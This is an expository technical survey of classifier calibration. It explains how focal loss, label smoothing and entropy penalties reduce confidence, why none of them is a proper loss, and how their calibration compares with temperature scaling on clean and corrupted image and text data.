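# Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties: does their calibration survive corrupted and adversarial inputs?

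## Calibration and the kinds of perturbed input

Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties are small changes to the loss function used to train a neural network classifier. Each makes the classifier less confident, which often brings its confidence closer to its accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. It is less clear whether this benefit lasts when inputs are noisy, come from a new source or have been altered by an attacker. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about vocabulary, because papers use "shift" for several different test conditions and base claims of good "uncertainty" on several different tests.

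### Confidence, calibration error and the Brier score

A classifier with K classes computes one score per class, its logits z_1, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers with confidence p are right with probability p. For example, about 80 of 100 answers with 80% confidence should be right.

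A finite test set holds too few answers at any exact confidence to check this directly, so the usual measure groups them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n test answers into M bins of equal width by confidence, most often 15, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. An ECE of 5 points means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. Because the absolute value hides the direction of the error, some papers also report the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. ECE is never smaller than the size of this gap.

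ECE has known weaknesses. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. It also ignores every probability except the largest. Even a model that ignores its input can get a perfect score. If 60% of the examples belong to one class, a model that always gives that class a probability of 60% has an ECE of zero.

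The Brier score needs no bins and does catch the useless model. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

where y_ik is 1 if k is the correct class of example i and 0 otherwise. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a two-class task, a right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.005 to the sum and a wrong one adds 1.805. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard decomposition: uncertainty (how mixed the labels are, which no model can alter), minus resolution (how far the predictions depart from the overall class frequencies), plus reliability (the calibration error proper). The model that always answers 60% has no reliability error but no resolution either. The price of this completeness is that a Brier score can improve because the model has become more accurate, with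 calibration no better than before, so careful studies give both numbers.

### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues tested the much larger networks of 2017 and found them overconfident, with an ECE of 4 to 10 points on most datasets and more on some. They linked the overconfidence to model size and weak regularisation, but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can lower the cross-entropy only by raising the network's confidence, and a large network has the capacity for its confidence to keep rising.

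Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the network unchanged and divides all its logits by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. The division never changes which logit is largest, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 points this way. They assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution.

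### Four test conditions

That assumption can fail in at least four ways, and they differ in whether the model could still be right.

| Condition | Example | Is there still a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A photograph with fog or sensor noise; a sentence with typing errors | Yes, the same as before the damage |
| Domain shift | X-rays from another hospital; reviews of kitchenware where the training data were film reviews | Yes, from the same list of classes |
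| No known class | A house number, for a classifier of animals and vehicles | No |
| Adversarial input | A photograph with tiny pixel changes computed to fool this particular model | Yes, the same as before the attack |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) distinguished corruption robustness from adversarial robustness in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy JPEG compression, at five severities each. Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy over such corruptions, which are chosen without regard to the model. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst change δ to the input within a small budget b, and finding that δ requires a search against the specific model. A model can therefore have high average accuracy on corrupted inputs and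 still do poorly in the worst case.

The "yes" in the corruption row becomes less certain as severity rises. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added synthetic cloud to satellite images, covering the whole picture at the highest severity. The land below still has a correct label, but the image may not show enough of the land to identify it. Mean accuracy at that severity was 15%.

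Domain shift has no set severity levels, and several properties of the data tend to change at once. Roschewitz and colleagues use eight datasets, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays for which the machine, patient population and disease prevalence all differ at once. They chose such data because results on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to realistic shifts.

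An input from outside the known classes has no correct label, so accuracy, ECE and Brier score can't be computed, and the only thing to check is whether the model's confidence is low. Ovadia and colleagues clearly separate such inputs from shifted inputs of known classes in their image experiments, but in their text experiment they train on ten newsgroups and call posts from ten other newsgroups "shifted". *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) makes the opposite mistake by using noisy CIFAR-10 images as an out-of-distribution set, alongside pictures of house numbers. This rewards a model for low confidence on every noisy image, even though these images still have correct labels. A model that recognises noisy frogs nine times in ten with 40% confidence is badly calibrated.

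### Three questions about confidence

ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. But a hospital that wants to send doubtful scans to a doctor needs right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so that a threshold can separate them. This use of confidence is called selective classification. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection requires familiar inputs to get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones.

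*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set up both ranking tests and scored them by AUROC. In selective classification, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In OOD detection, it compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones in the same way. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

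An invented example shows that a model can do well on one of calibration, error detection and OOD detection while doing badly on the others. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 50% because its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Model B assigns 99% to its 80 right answers and 97% to its 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 100%, because a threshold at 98% separates all the errors from the right answers. But its mean confidence is 98.6% and its accuracy is 80%, so with the usual 15 bins its ECE is 18.6 points. If model B also assigns 99.5% confidence to every image from outside its classes, its AUROC for OOD detection is 0%, because it is more confident on every unfamiliar input than on any familiar one.

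Real models show milder versions of this. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose wrong answers had a mean confidence of 80%. That confidence is useless as a literal probability, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the recalibration method with the best ECE lowered AUROC in most cases. It replaces each confidence with one of about ten fixed values, which erases the finer differences that a ranking needs.

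Temperature scaling can correct average confidence but has almost no effect on the ranking of inputs by confidence (with more than two classes, it can swap some inputs). *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that it lowers ECE without improving selective classification. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation between ECE and AUROC in these models is generally low and sometimes close to zero. An improvement on one of the three questions therefore does not establish an improvement on the other two.

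### What a clean-data temperature leaves behind

A hypothetical model has 90% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on clean images. On corrupted images, its accuracy falls to 70% but its mean confidence falls only to 88%, so the gap between them grows from 5 to 18 points. A temperature fitted on clean data then lowers mean confidence to 90% on clean images and 82% on corrupted ones.

| | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap |
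|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 95% | 5 | 90% | 0 |
| Corrupted | 70% | 88% | 18 | 82% | 12 |

Temperature scaling closes the clean gap but leaves 12 points of the corrupted gap. In a two-class task where all answers within a row share the same confidence, T = 1.34 lowers confidence on clean images from 95% to 90%, which matches their accuracy. The same T lowers confidence on corrupted images from 88% to only 82%, while their accuracy is 70%. Closing that gap would take T = 2.35, which would lower confidence on the clean images to 78%, 12 points below their accuracy. No single temperature works for both sets, and the one needed for corrupted images can't be estimated from the clean data.

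In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean validation data and then tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Calibration got worse with intensity for every method they tried. Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on the corrupted images, so later papers slightly overstate the result when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that the method fails under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the median ECE from 12.7 to 4.9 points. Much more error remained on the harder corruptions, where temperature scaling lowered the 75th percentile of ECE from 28.8 to 18.0 points, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks reached 11.0. On ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the 75th percentile fell only from 16.4 to 12.9. Temperature scaling made calibration worse in one experiment, on advertising clicks with randomly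 scrambled input features, where the median ECE rose from 9.7 to 11.3.

The same result held for newer models seven years later. Lehmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image encoders and fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset. Under moderate cloud, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had an average ECE of 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. Their ECE on clean images was only about 3 points, so presumably there was little overconfidence for the fitted temperatures to correct, and scaling therefore had little effect on the cloudy images.

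*Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 15.66 to 13.85 points at the mildest severity and from 32.96 to 29.27 at the highest. But the same model still had an ECE of 9.43 points on clean images after scaling. A single temperature therefore suited it poorly even without corruption, which weakens this result as evidence about corruption.

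Corruption can spoil the ranking too, though not always in step. In the satellite study, discarding the least confident tenth of the answers raised accuracy on clean images, and the gain shrank to nothing as severity rose. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of medical image encoders, reports a gentler picture: some models still separated the classes well on corrupted images while their ECE rose by about ten points. (AUROC there measures the separation between diagnoses, which is a different thing from separating right answers from wrong ones.)

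### Why changes to the loss became the baseline

Mukhoti and colleagues cite the failure of temperature scaling under shift as one reason for changing the training loss instead. The hope is that if a network never learns extreme confidence, its confidence will not have to fall as far when the input degrades. Ensembles did better than temperature scaling in the 2019 comparison, but ten networks take ten times as much compute to train and run. Other methods need a new output layer or extra images from outside the task.

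Changing the loss leaves the architecture as it is, requires no data beyond the training set, and adds only one number to choose (γ for focal loss, α for label smoothing, β for the entropy penalty). Roschewitz and colleagues note that most deep learning frameworks now include all three. Anyone who proposes a more demanding method can run them as a comparison with an afternoon's work plus the training time, and reviewers now expect this. The main practical limit is that the user must be able to train the model, which rules out proprietary systems and makes the losses less convenient than recalibration for very large models.

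The one number still has to be chosen without the shifted test set, because in practice nobody has that set in advance. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore used calibration on unshifted data to fix α at 0.05 and β at 0.1 for all eight of their tasks. The temperature in the worked example came from clean data for the same reason.

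## How the three losses lower confidence

For a training example whose correct class is c, cross-entropy is L = −log p_c. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class j is

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − q_j

where q is the label written as a distribution, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Each step of gradient descent therefore pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − p_c and pushes every wrong logit down in proportion to its probability. The push weakens as p_c approaches 1 but never disappears, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the logits are infinitely far apart.

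*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses linear classifiers trained on separable data, which some choice of weights classifies without error. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights doubles all its logits and lowers the cross-entropy loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The paper proves that under gradient descent the loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the length of the weight vector grows like log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold and roughly doubles that length.

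Meanwhile, the direction of the weights, which determines the predicted classes, slowly approaches the one that leaves the widest margin around the training examples. Long training can therefore improve accuracy while inflating confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues found this trade-off in a deep network trained with cross-entropy. When they kept the model from partway through training that had the best ECE on validation data, calibration improved but test error was significantly higher.

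The theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted case, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include, makes the minimum finite. In practice, training still resembles the theory. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs (passes through the training set). By epoch 300 it classified every training image correctly, yet further training kept moving images into the highest-confidence bin. Average cross-entropy on the test images rose after epoch 150. The whole rise came from misclassified images, on which the network grew increasingly confident in a wrong class.

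### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the label with a softer target t, so that the push on the logits stops at a finite point:

t_k = (1 − α)·q_k + α/K

L = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − t_j

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one. Once the predicted probability of the correct class, p_c, passes 0.91, the gradient changes sign and training lowers p_c. A network that fits this target exactly keeps its correct logit log(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 above the others, whereas under cross-entropy with one-hot targets the gap can grow without limit.

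Papers use different symbols for the same quantities, so a value copied from one paper to another needs checking. The smoothed share α is written ε in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods whose benchmark fixes it at 0.1. It is β in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025). Roschewitz and colleagues call it λ and use α for the strength of the entropy penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues call the share α, as here, but divide all of it among the wrong classes, so the correct class keeps 1 − α instead of 1 − α + α/K. This hardly matters with many classes, but with two classes their α = 0.05 gives the same loss as α = 0.1 here.

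### The entropy penalty

The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes have equal shares. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of it from the loss:

L = −log p_c − β·H(p)

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − q_j + β·p_j·(log p_j + H(p))

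The added term lowers the logits of classes whose probability exceeds e^(−H(p)) and raises the others. Because it is multiplied by p_j, it barely changes the logits of classes with tiny probabilities. When one class has nearly all the probability, log p_j + H(p) is close to zero for that class, so the penalty has almost no effect on any logit.

If the network can fit an example perfectly, the gradient of the loss with an entropy penalty is zero when the logit gap between the correct class and each of the others is 1/(β·p_c). At β = 0.1 the gap is about 10, so confidence in a two-class task settles at 99.995%. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 would hold the same example at 95%, so equal values of α and β lower confidence by very different amounts.

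The best β also varies a lot between tasks. Pereyra and colleagues found 0.1 best for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for handwritten digits, 2.0 for language modelling and 2.5 for translation, while their best α was 0.1 on all four. They were looking for accurate models and did not measure calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues cite this paper when they describe a strength of 0.1 as working well across tasks, but 0.1 was the best β only for CIFAR-10.

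### Two directions of the same divergence

Both losses penalise distance from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, but they measure that distance in opposite directions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ_k a_k log(a_k/b_k). It is zero when a and b are equal, and swapping a and b usually changes its value. Up to constants that do not affect training,

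label smoothing: L = (1 − α)·(−log p_c) + α·KL(u‖p)

entropy penalty: L = −log p_c + β·KL(p‖u)

(Pereyra and colleagues print the first of these with a minus sign before the KL term. That must be a slip, since it would reward confidence.)

The direction of the KL divergence matters most for very small probabilities. KL(u‖p) averages −log p_k over all classes with equal weight, so it goes to infinity if any class's probability goes to zero. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its own probability and can never exceed log K. If the wrong class's probability in a two-class task falls from 1% to one in a million, KL(u‖p) rises from 1.6 to 6.2, while KL(p‖u) rises only from 0.64 to 0.69.

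Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, placed label smoothing and the entropy penalty at opposite ends of one continuous family of penalties. They proved that only the label-smoothing end becomes infinite when a model gives a word zero probability. They saw this as a drawback for language generation, where a model should be able to rule out an ungrammatical next word completely. In their translation experiments, however, the two ends gave similar quality once they had tuned the strength of each. On one German–English dataset the gains were 1.5 and 1.8 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The infinite penalty could matter more for calibration, because it affects whether a network can still reach extreme confidence on examples it has memorised.

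### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where patches of empty background vastly outnumber objects and are mostly easy to recognise. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network learns an example:

L = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is short for p_c, and γ = 0 gives back cross-entropy. The product rule yields the gradient. Differentiating the logarithm gives −(1 − p)^γ/p, and differentiating the factor gives γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p. Together they equal the cross-entropy derivative, −1/p, times

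g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ·p·(1 − p)^(γ−1)·log p

and therefore

∂L/∂z_j = g(p, γ)·(p_j − q_j)

Focal loss thus pushes the logits in the same direction as cross-entropy on each example and changes only the gradient's size, by a factor of g. At γ = 3, g is 1.29 when p = 0.1, 0.38 when p = 0.5 and 0.004 when p = 0.9, so an example that the network already gets right with 90% confidence has almost no further influence on training.

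The function g starts at 1 when p = 0, rises, then falls back through 1 and reaches 0 at p = 1. The crossing point is exactly 1/e (about 0.37) for γ = 1, about 0.25 for γ = 3, and about 0.2 for γ = 5. Below it, focal loss gives larger steps than cross-entropy, even though the loss is smaller at every p. The second term of g makes the steps larger, because raising p also reduces the factor (1 − p)^γ, which lowers the loss further.

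Mukhoti and colleagues used these crossing points to build FLSD-53, a version of focal loss that sets γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. This makes steps larger than under cross-entropy for nearly all examples with p below 0.25, and smaller for those above. A much larger γ would not work. At γ = 7, g has already fallen to about 0.05 when p reaches 0.5, so training would stall there.

Focal loss slows the growth of confidence but does not cap it, because the loss is still lowest when the correct class has probability p = 1, as with cross-entropy. In a linear two-class model with a large logit margin m, cross-entropy shrinks like e^(−m) and focal loss like e^(−(γ+1)m). The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers both losses and implies that the length of the weight vector grows like log t/(γ + 1) over t training steps, with γ = 0 for cross-entropy. After the same long training,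 the weight vector under focal loss with γ = 3 is therefore about a quarter as long as under cross-entropy.

#### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues also gave a more general argument linking focal loss to the entropy penalty. In it, the loss for a label distribution q is L = −Σ_k q_k (1 − p_k)^γ log p_k, with γ ≥ 1.

1. Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − p_k)^γ ≥ 1 − γp_k. Since −log p_k is never negative, L ≥ −Σ_k q_k log p_k + γ Σ_k q_k p_k log p_k.
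2. Every p_k log p_k is zero or negative and every q_k is at most 1. Replacing each q_k in the last sum by 1 can only make that sum smaller, and it then equals −H(p). Hence L ≥ −Σ_k q_k log p_k − γH(p).
3. The first term on the right is KL(q‖p) + H(q), and H(q) is never negative. Therefore

L ≥ KL(q‖p) − γH(p)

The right-hand side is cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of strength γ. Many later papers cite the bound as the reason focal loss calibrates, but it is weak support for that claim. Minimizing L does not necessarily minimize a lower bound on it, and this bound is very loose: with two classes, γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the loss is 0.0001 and the bound is −0.87. For an ordinary label, L is lowest at p = 1, while the right-hand side is lowest at some p below 1. The gradient factor g is exact, so it is a better guide to what focal loss does.

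### Why none of the three is proper

So far each training example has had one certain label, but real inputs can be ambiguous. Suppose that class k is correct with probability η_k among inputs that look the same. A loss is proper if predicting these true probabilities minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Cross-entropy and squared error are the standard examples (*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, 2025). With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on a strictly proper loss leads to calibrated probabilities.

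Setting the expected gradients to zero gives the best prediction p under each modified loss:

- Label smoothing: p_k = (1 − α)·η_k + α/K.
- Entropy penalty: p_k + β·p_k·(log p_k + H(p)) = η_k.
- Focal loss: p_k / g(p_k, γ) is proportional to η_k.

None of these gives p = η in general, so none of the losses is proper. Suppose one class in a two-class task has a true probability of 0.9. Under label smoothing with α = 0.1, the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.86. For the entropy penalty with β = 0.1, it is 0.879, because the penalty term adds 0.021 and brings the left-hand side to 0.9. For focal loss with γ = 1, it is 0.774, because dividing 0.774 and 0.226 by their values of g gives 1.82 and 0.20, which match the 9 to 1 ratio of the true probabilities.

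| True probability | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 59% | 56% | 53% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% | 77% | 65% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% | 93% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At common settings, focal loss lowers confidence on ambiguous inputs by far the most of the three. With γ = 3, the best prediction for a label whose true probability is 99% is only 78%. When the label is certain, focal loss doesn't change the best prediction. Only label smoothing substantially lowers the best prediction in the bottom row.

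*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved the general results for focal loss. The prediction that minimizes expected focal loss always ranks the classes correctly, so calibration can worsen without reducing accuracy. Whenever this prediction gives the top class a probability between 50% and 100%, that probability is too low. With many classes, a low top probability can instead be too high. For γ = 1, a top probability of 13.5% or less is too high, unless all the classes with nonzero probability share it equally. Such cases arise in a task with 1,000 classes, and the entropy bound does not reveal them.

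They also showed how to undo the distortion. Dividing each predicted probability by its value of g and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers the true probabilities exactly, if training has found the best prediction. The correction needs no held-out data. In tests, it lowered ECE on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but raised ECE on CIFAR-10.

### Two errors that cancel

If focal loss's ideal prediction is underconfident, correcting the underconfidence should help, but it didn't on CIFAR-10. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggested that a large network trained on limited data memorises its labels and becomes overconfident on new inputs. In their account, focal loss's underconfidence partly offsets this overconfidence, and the correction removes that offset. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and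 it rose to 3 when they trained the 110-layer network on only a tenth of the data. In a separate comparison on 30 datasets, focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024) proved in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that focal loss is a fixed map that raises confidence, followed by a proper loss. The map is the same correction that Charoenphakdee and colleagues had derived. Training with focal loss is therefore equivalent to adding a sharpening layer on top of the softmax, training the sharpened output with a proper loss, and removing the layer before use. Training calibrates the sharpened probabilities, so the probabilities the user sees are flatter than the calibrated ones.

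The paper's example is a group of 100 identical training inputs, 80 of them positive. Training with a proper loss leads to a prediction of 0.8, while focal loss with γ = 2 leads to about 0.63 (the paper's figure is "around 0.62"). The map converts that value back to 0.8.

With two classes, the map is almost the same as temperature scaling. Multiplying the logits by 0.95γ + 0.85 reproduces it to within a tenth of a percentage point. For γ = 1 the factor is 1.8, so a focal-loss model is roughly as confident as a calibrated model with its logits divided by 1.8. The factor is about 0.64γ + 0.91 with three classes and about 0.47γ + 0.85 with four, though here the match can be off by as much as 8 percentage points. The same γ therefore lowers confidence less when there are more classes.

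The sharpening map may explain why focal loss does well on test data. At common values of γ, it acts like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, while networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 after training. If focal loss produces the same overconfidence between training and test data as cross-entropy does, the product of the two temperatures is about 1, and no further scaling is necessary.

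The argument depends heavily on that condition, and their own experiments suggest that the cancellation is only approximate. They trained 50-layer networks and chose each temperature by ECE on validation data. On CIFAR-10, the chosen temperature was 1.72 for cross-entropy and 0.77 for focal loss with γ = 3, so the focal-loss model was underconfident before scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 2.5 and 1.1 for the same architecture, dataset and γ, with a largely similar training recipe. The same γ therefore left one focal-loss model underconfident and the other somewhat overconfident. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) modifies focal loss to reduce this underconfidence.

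The explanation also depends on the network not fitting its training labels completely. If the network could give every training label a probability of 1, focal loss would allow it, as the bottom row of the table shows, and there would be no underconfidence on the training data to offset overconfidence on new images. The benefit would then have to come from the slower growth of the logits, so it would depend on when training stops and how strong the weight decay is. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

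### One penalty on logit distances?

A different attempt at unification comes from Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Margin*. They looked at the distance from the largest logit to each of the others and argued that all three losses approximate a single linear penalty on the average distance:

D = (1/K)·Σ_k (max_j z_j − z_k)

For label smoothing the argument is tight. Writing KL(u‖p) in terms of the logits gives

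KL(u‖p) ≤ D ≤ KL(u‖p) + log K

so the two can never differ by more than log K, however large the logits become. Label smoothing therefore pulls the logits together with a nearly constant force. Taken alone, that force would make all logits equal and the prediction useless. Cross-entropy prevents this, but Liu and colleagues argue that the constant pull still gets in the way of a good compromise between accuracy and calibration.

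The claim is less convincing for the other two losses. The entropy penalty favours equal logits, but KL(p‖u) levels off at log K while D keeps growing, so the penalty is far from linear in D when confidence is extreme. For focal loss, the argument rests on the loose entropy bound. All three losses push towards smaller logit distances on ambiguous inputs, but with different strengths.

Park, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *ACLS*, reached a similar conclusion by analysing gradients. They interpret a group of calibration losses as label smoothing with different rules for the target, and they list FLSD-53 among those with a constant amount of smoothing. The exact gradient, however, implies a target that varies with the prediction. On the correct logit, focal loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy with a target of p + g(p, γ)·(1 − p). At γ = 3, that target is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 0.9004 when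 p = 0.9, and the gap between target and prediction becomes negligible as confidence rises.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise logit distances only for the amount by which they exceed a margin. Pereyra and colleagues had earlier applied their entropy penalty only when entropy fell below a threshold, but they dropped the threshold for most experiments to avoid tuning a second number. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Park and colleagues report an ECE of 3.17 points for label smoothing, 2.91 for FLSD-53 and 1.64 for the margin version. Such results suggest that a penalty that always applies is not the best way to lower confidence, at least on clean test data.

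### Caution set on familiar data

Users have to set α, β and γ on data like the training data, and adaptive versions of the losses have the same limitation. *AdaFocal* (2022) adjusts γ during training according to the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it measures that gap on validation data that also resembles the training data. The loss is not used after training, so it cannot adjust the network's confidence in response to fog or typing errors.

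In the two-class example from the previous section, clean images needed a temperature of 1.34 and corrupted images needed 2.35. If focal loss only shrank the logits, these temperatures would correspond to γ ≈ 0.5 and γ ≈ 1.6 under Komisarenko and Kull's approximation, so, as with temperature, no single γ would suit both sets.

A network trained with a modified loss can be better calibrated under corruption than one with temperature scaling only if the loss changes more than the scale of the logits. Unlike a temperature, the loss acts throughout training and can change the features the network learns. This might make the logits shrink further when an input is corrupted, but none of the derivations above shows that it does.

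## The case that focal loss helps on corrupted images

Networks make more errors on corrupted images, so calibration there depends heavily on how confident a network is when it is wrong. Late in training, cross-entropy makes a network more and more confident in its wrong answers on test images, a pattern that Mukhoti and colleagues call peaking "at the wrong place". Focal loss greatly reduces the effect of examples the network has already learned, which should prevent much of this rise in confidence. The extra errors on noisy images should then come with lower confidence, even though the network was never trained on that noise. By contrast, a temperature fitted on clean data may be too small for corrupted images.

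Training curves support the first half of this argument. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. From epoch 150, the average cross-entropy on misclassified test images rose steeply for the network trained with cross-entropy and much less for the three trained with focal loss. The entropy of those wrong predictions was also marginally higher under focal loss.

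It is harder to show that focal loss does anything temperature scaling could not. In the simplest experiment, a linear classifier learned a two-class task in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier made almost all its test mistakes at more than 90% confidence when trained with cross-entropy, and was much less confident in its mistakes when trained with focal loss. But the two losses gave the same decision boundary, and the weight vectors differed only in length, so dividing the cross-entropy logits by a constant would have had the same effect.

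Deep networks trained with focal loss seem to differ from those trained with cross-entropy by more than the scale of their logits. After temperature scaling, a 110-layer network trained with cross-entropy gave more than 99% confidence to 11.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and 97.4% of those answers were right. The same network trained with FLSD-53 (focal loss with γ = 5 or 3, depending on the example) gave that much confidence to 31.1% of the images and got 99.7% of them right. If only the scale had differed, temperature scaling should have made the two networks' results much more alike.

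### Results on clean images

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the losses on 11 combinations of dataset and network. Eight paired CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network, which was ResNet-50, ResNet-110, Wide-ResNet-26-10 or DenseNet-121. The ninth was ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. The last two were text tasks. In one, a small convolutional network sorted posts into 20 newsgroups. In the other, a Tree-LSTM, which follows the grammatical structure of a sentence, classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative.

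The baselines were cross-entropy, label smoothing with α = 0.05, Brier loss (training directly on the Brier score), and MMCE, which adds a differentiable estimate of calibration error to cross-entropy. For every model, they also chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on validation data. The table gives ECE in percentage points before and after this temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier loss | FLSD-53 |
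|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 7.81 → 4.01 | 6.52 → 3.64 | 4.50 → 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 → 4.27 | 12.89 → 7.52 | 5.17 → 2.29 | 3.73 → 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 2.96 → 1.67 | 1.82 → 1.08 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 | 15.23 → 6.51 | 4.44 → 4.13 | 1.76 → 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups, CNN | 17.92 → 2.39 | 4.79 → 2.54 | 13.58 → 3.22 | 6.92 → 2.19 |
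| Film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.37 → 2.62 | 4.84 → 4.11 | 9.01 → 2.79 | 9.19 → 1.83 |

FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 combinations before temperature scaling and in all 11 after it. Its error rate was lower than that of cross-entropy in six combinations and at most 1.3 percentage points higher in the other five. On the two CIFAR datasets, the best temperatures were between 2.1 and 2.8 for cross-entropy and between 0.9 and 1.2 for FLSD-53, so FLSD-53's confidence was already about right before scaling.

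Temperature scaling removes most of the advantage, though. On CIFAR-10 the difference between scaled cross-entropy and scaled FLSD-53 was never more than 0.4 points. Scaled cross-entropy also beat unscaled FLSD-53 in eight of the 11 combinations, so on clean data focal loss is no substitute for recalibration if held-out labels are available. Label smoothing looks worse still, with a higher ECE than cross-entropy every time both were scaled.

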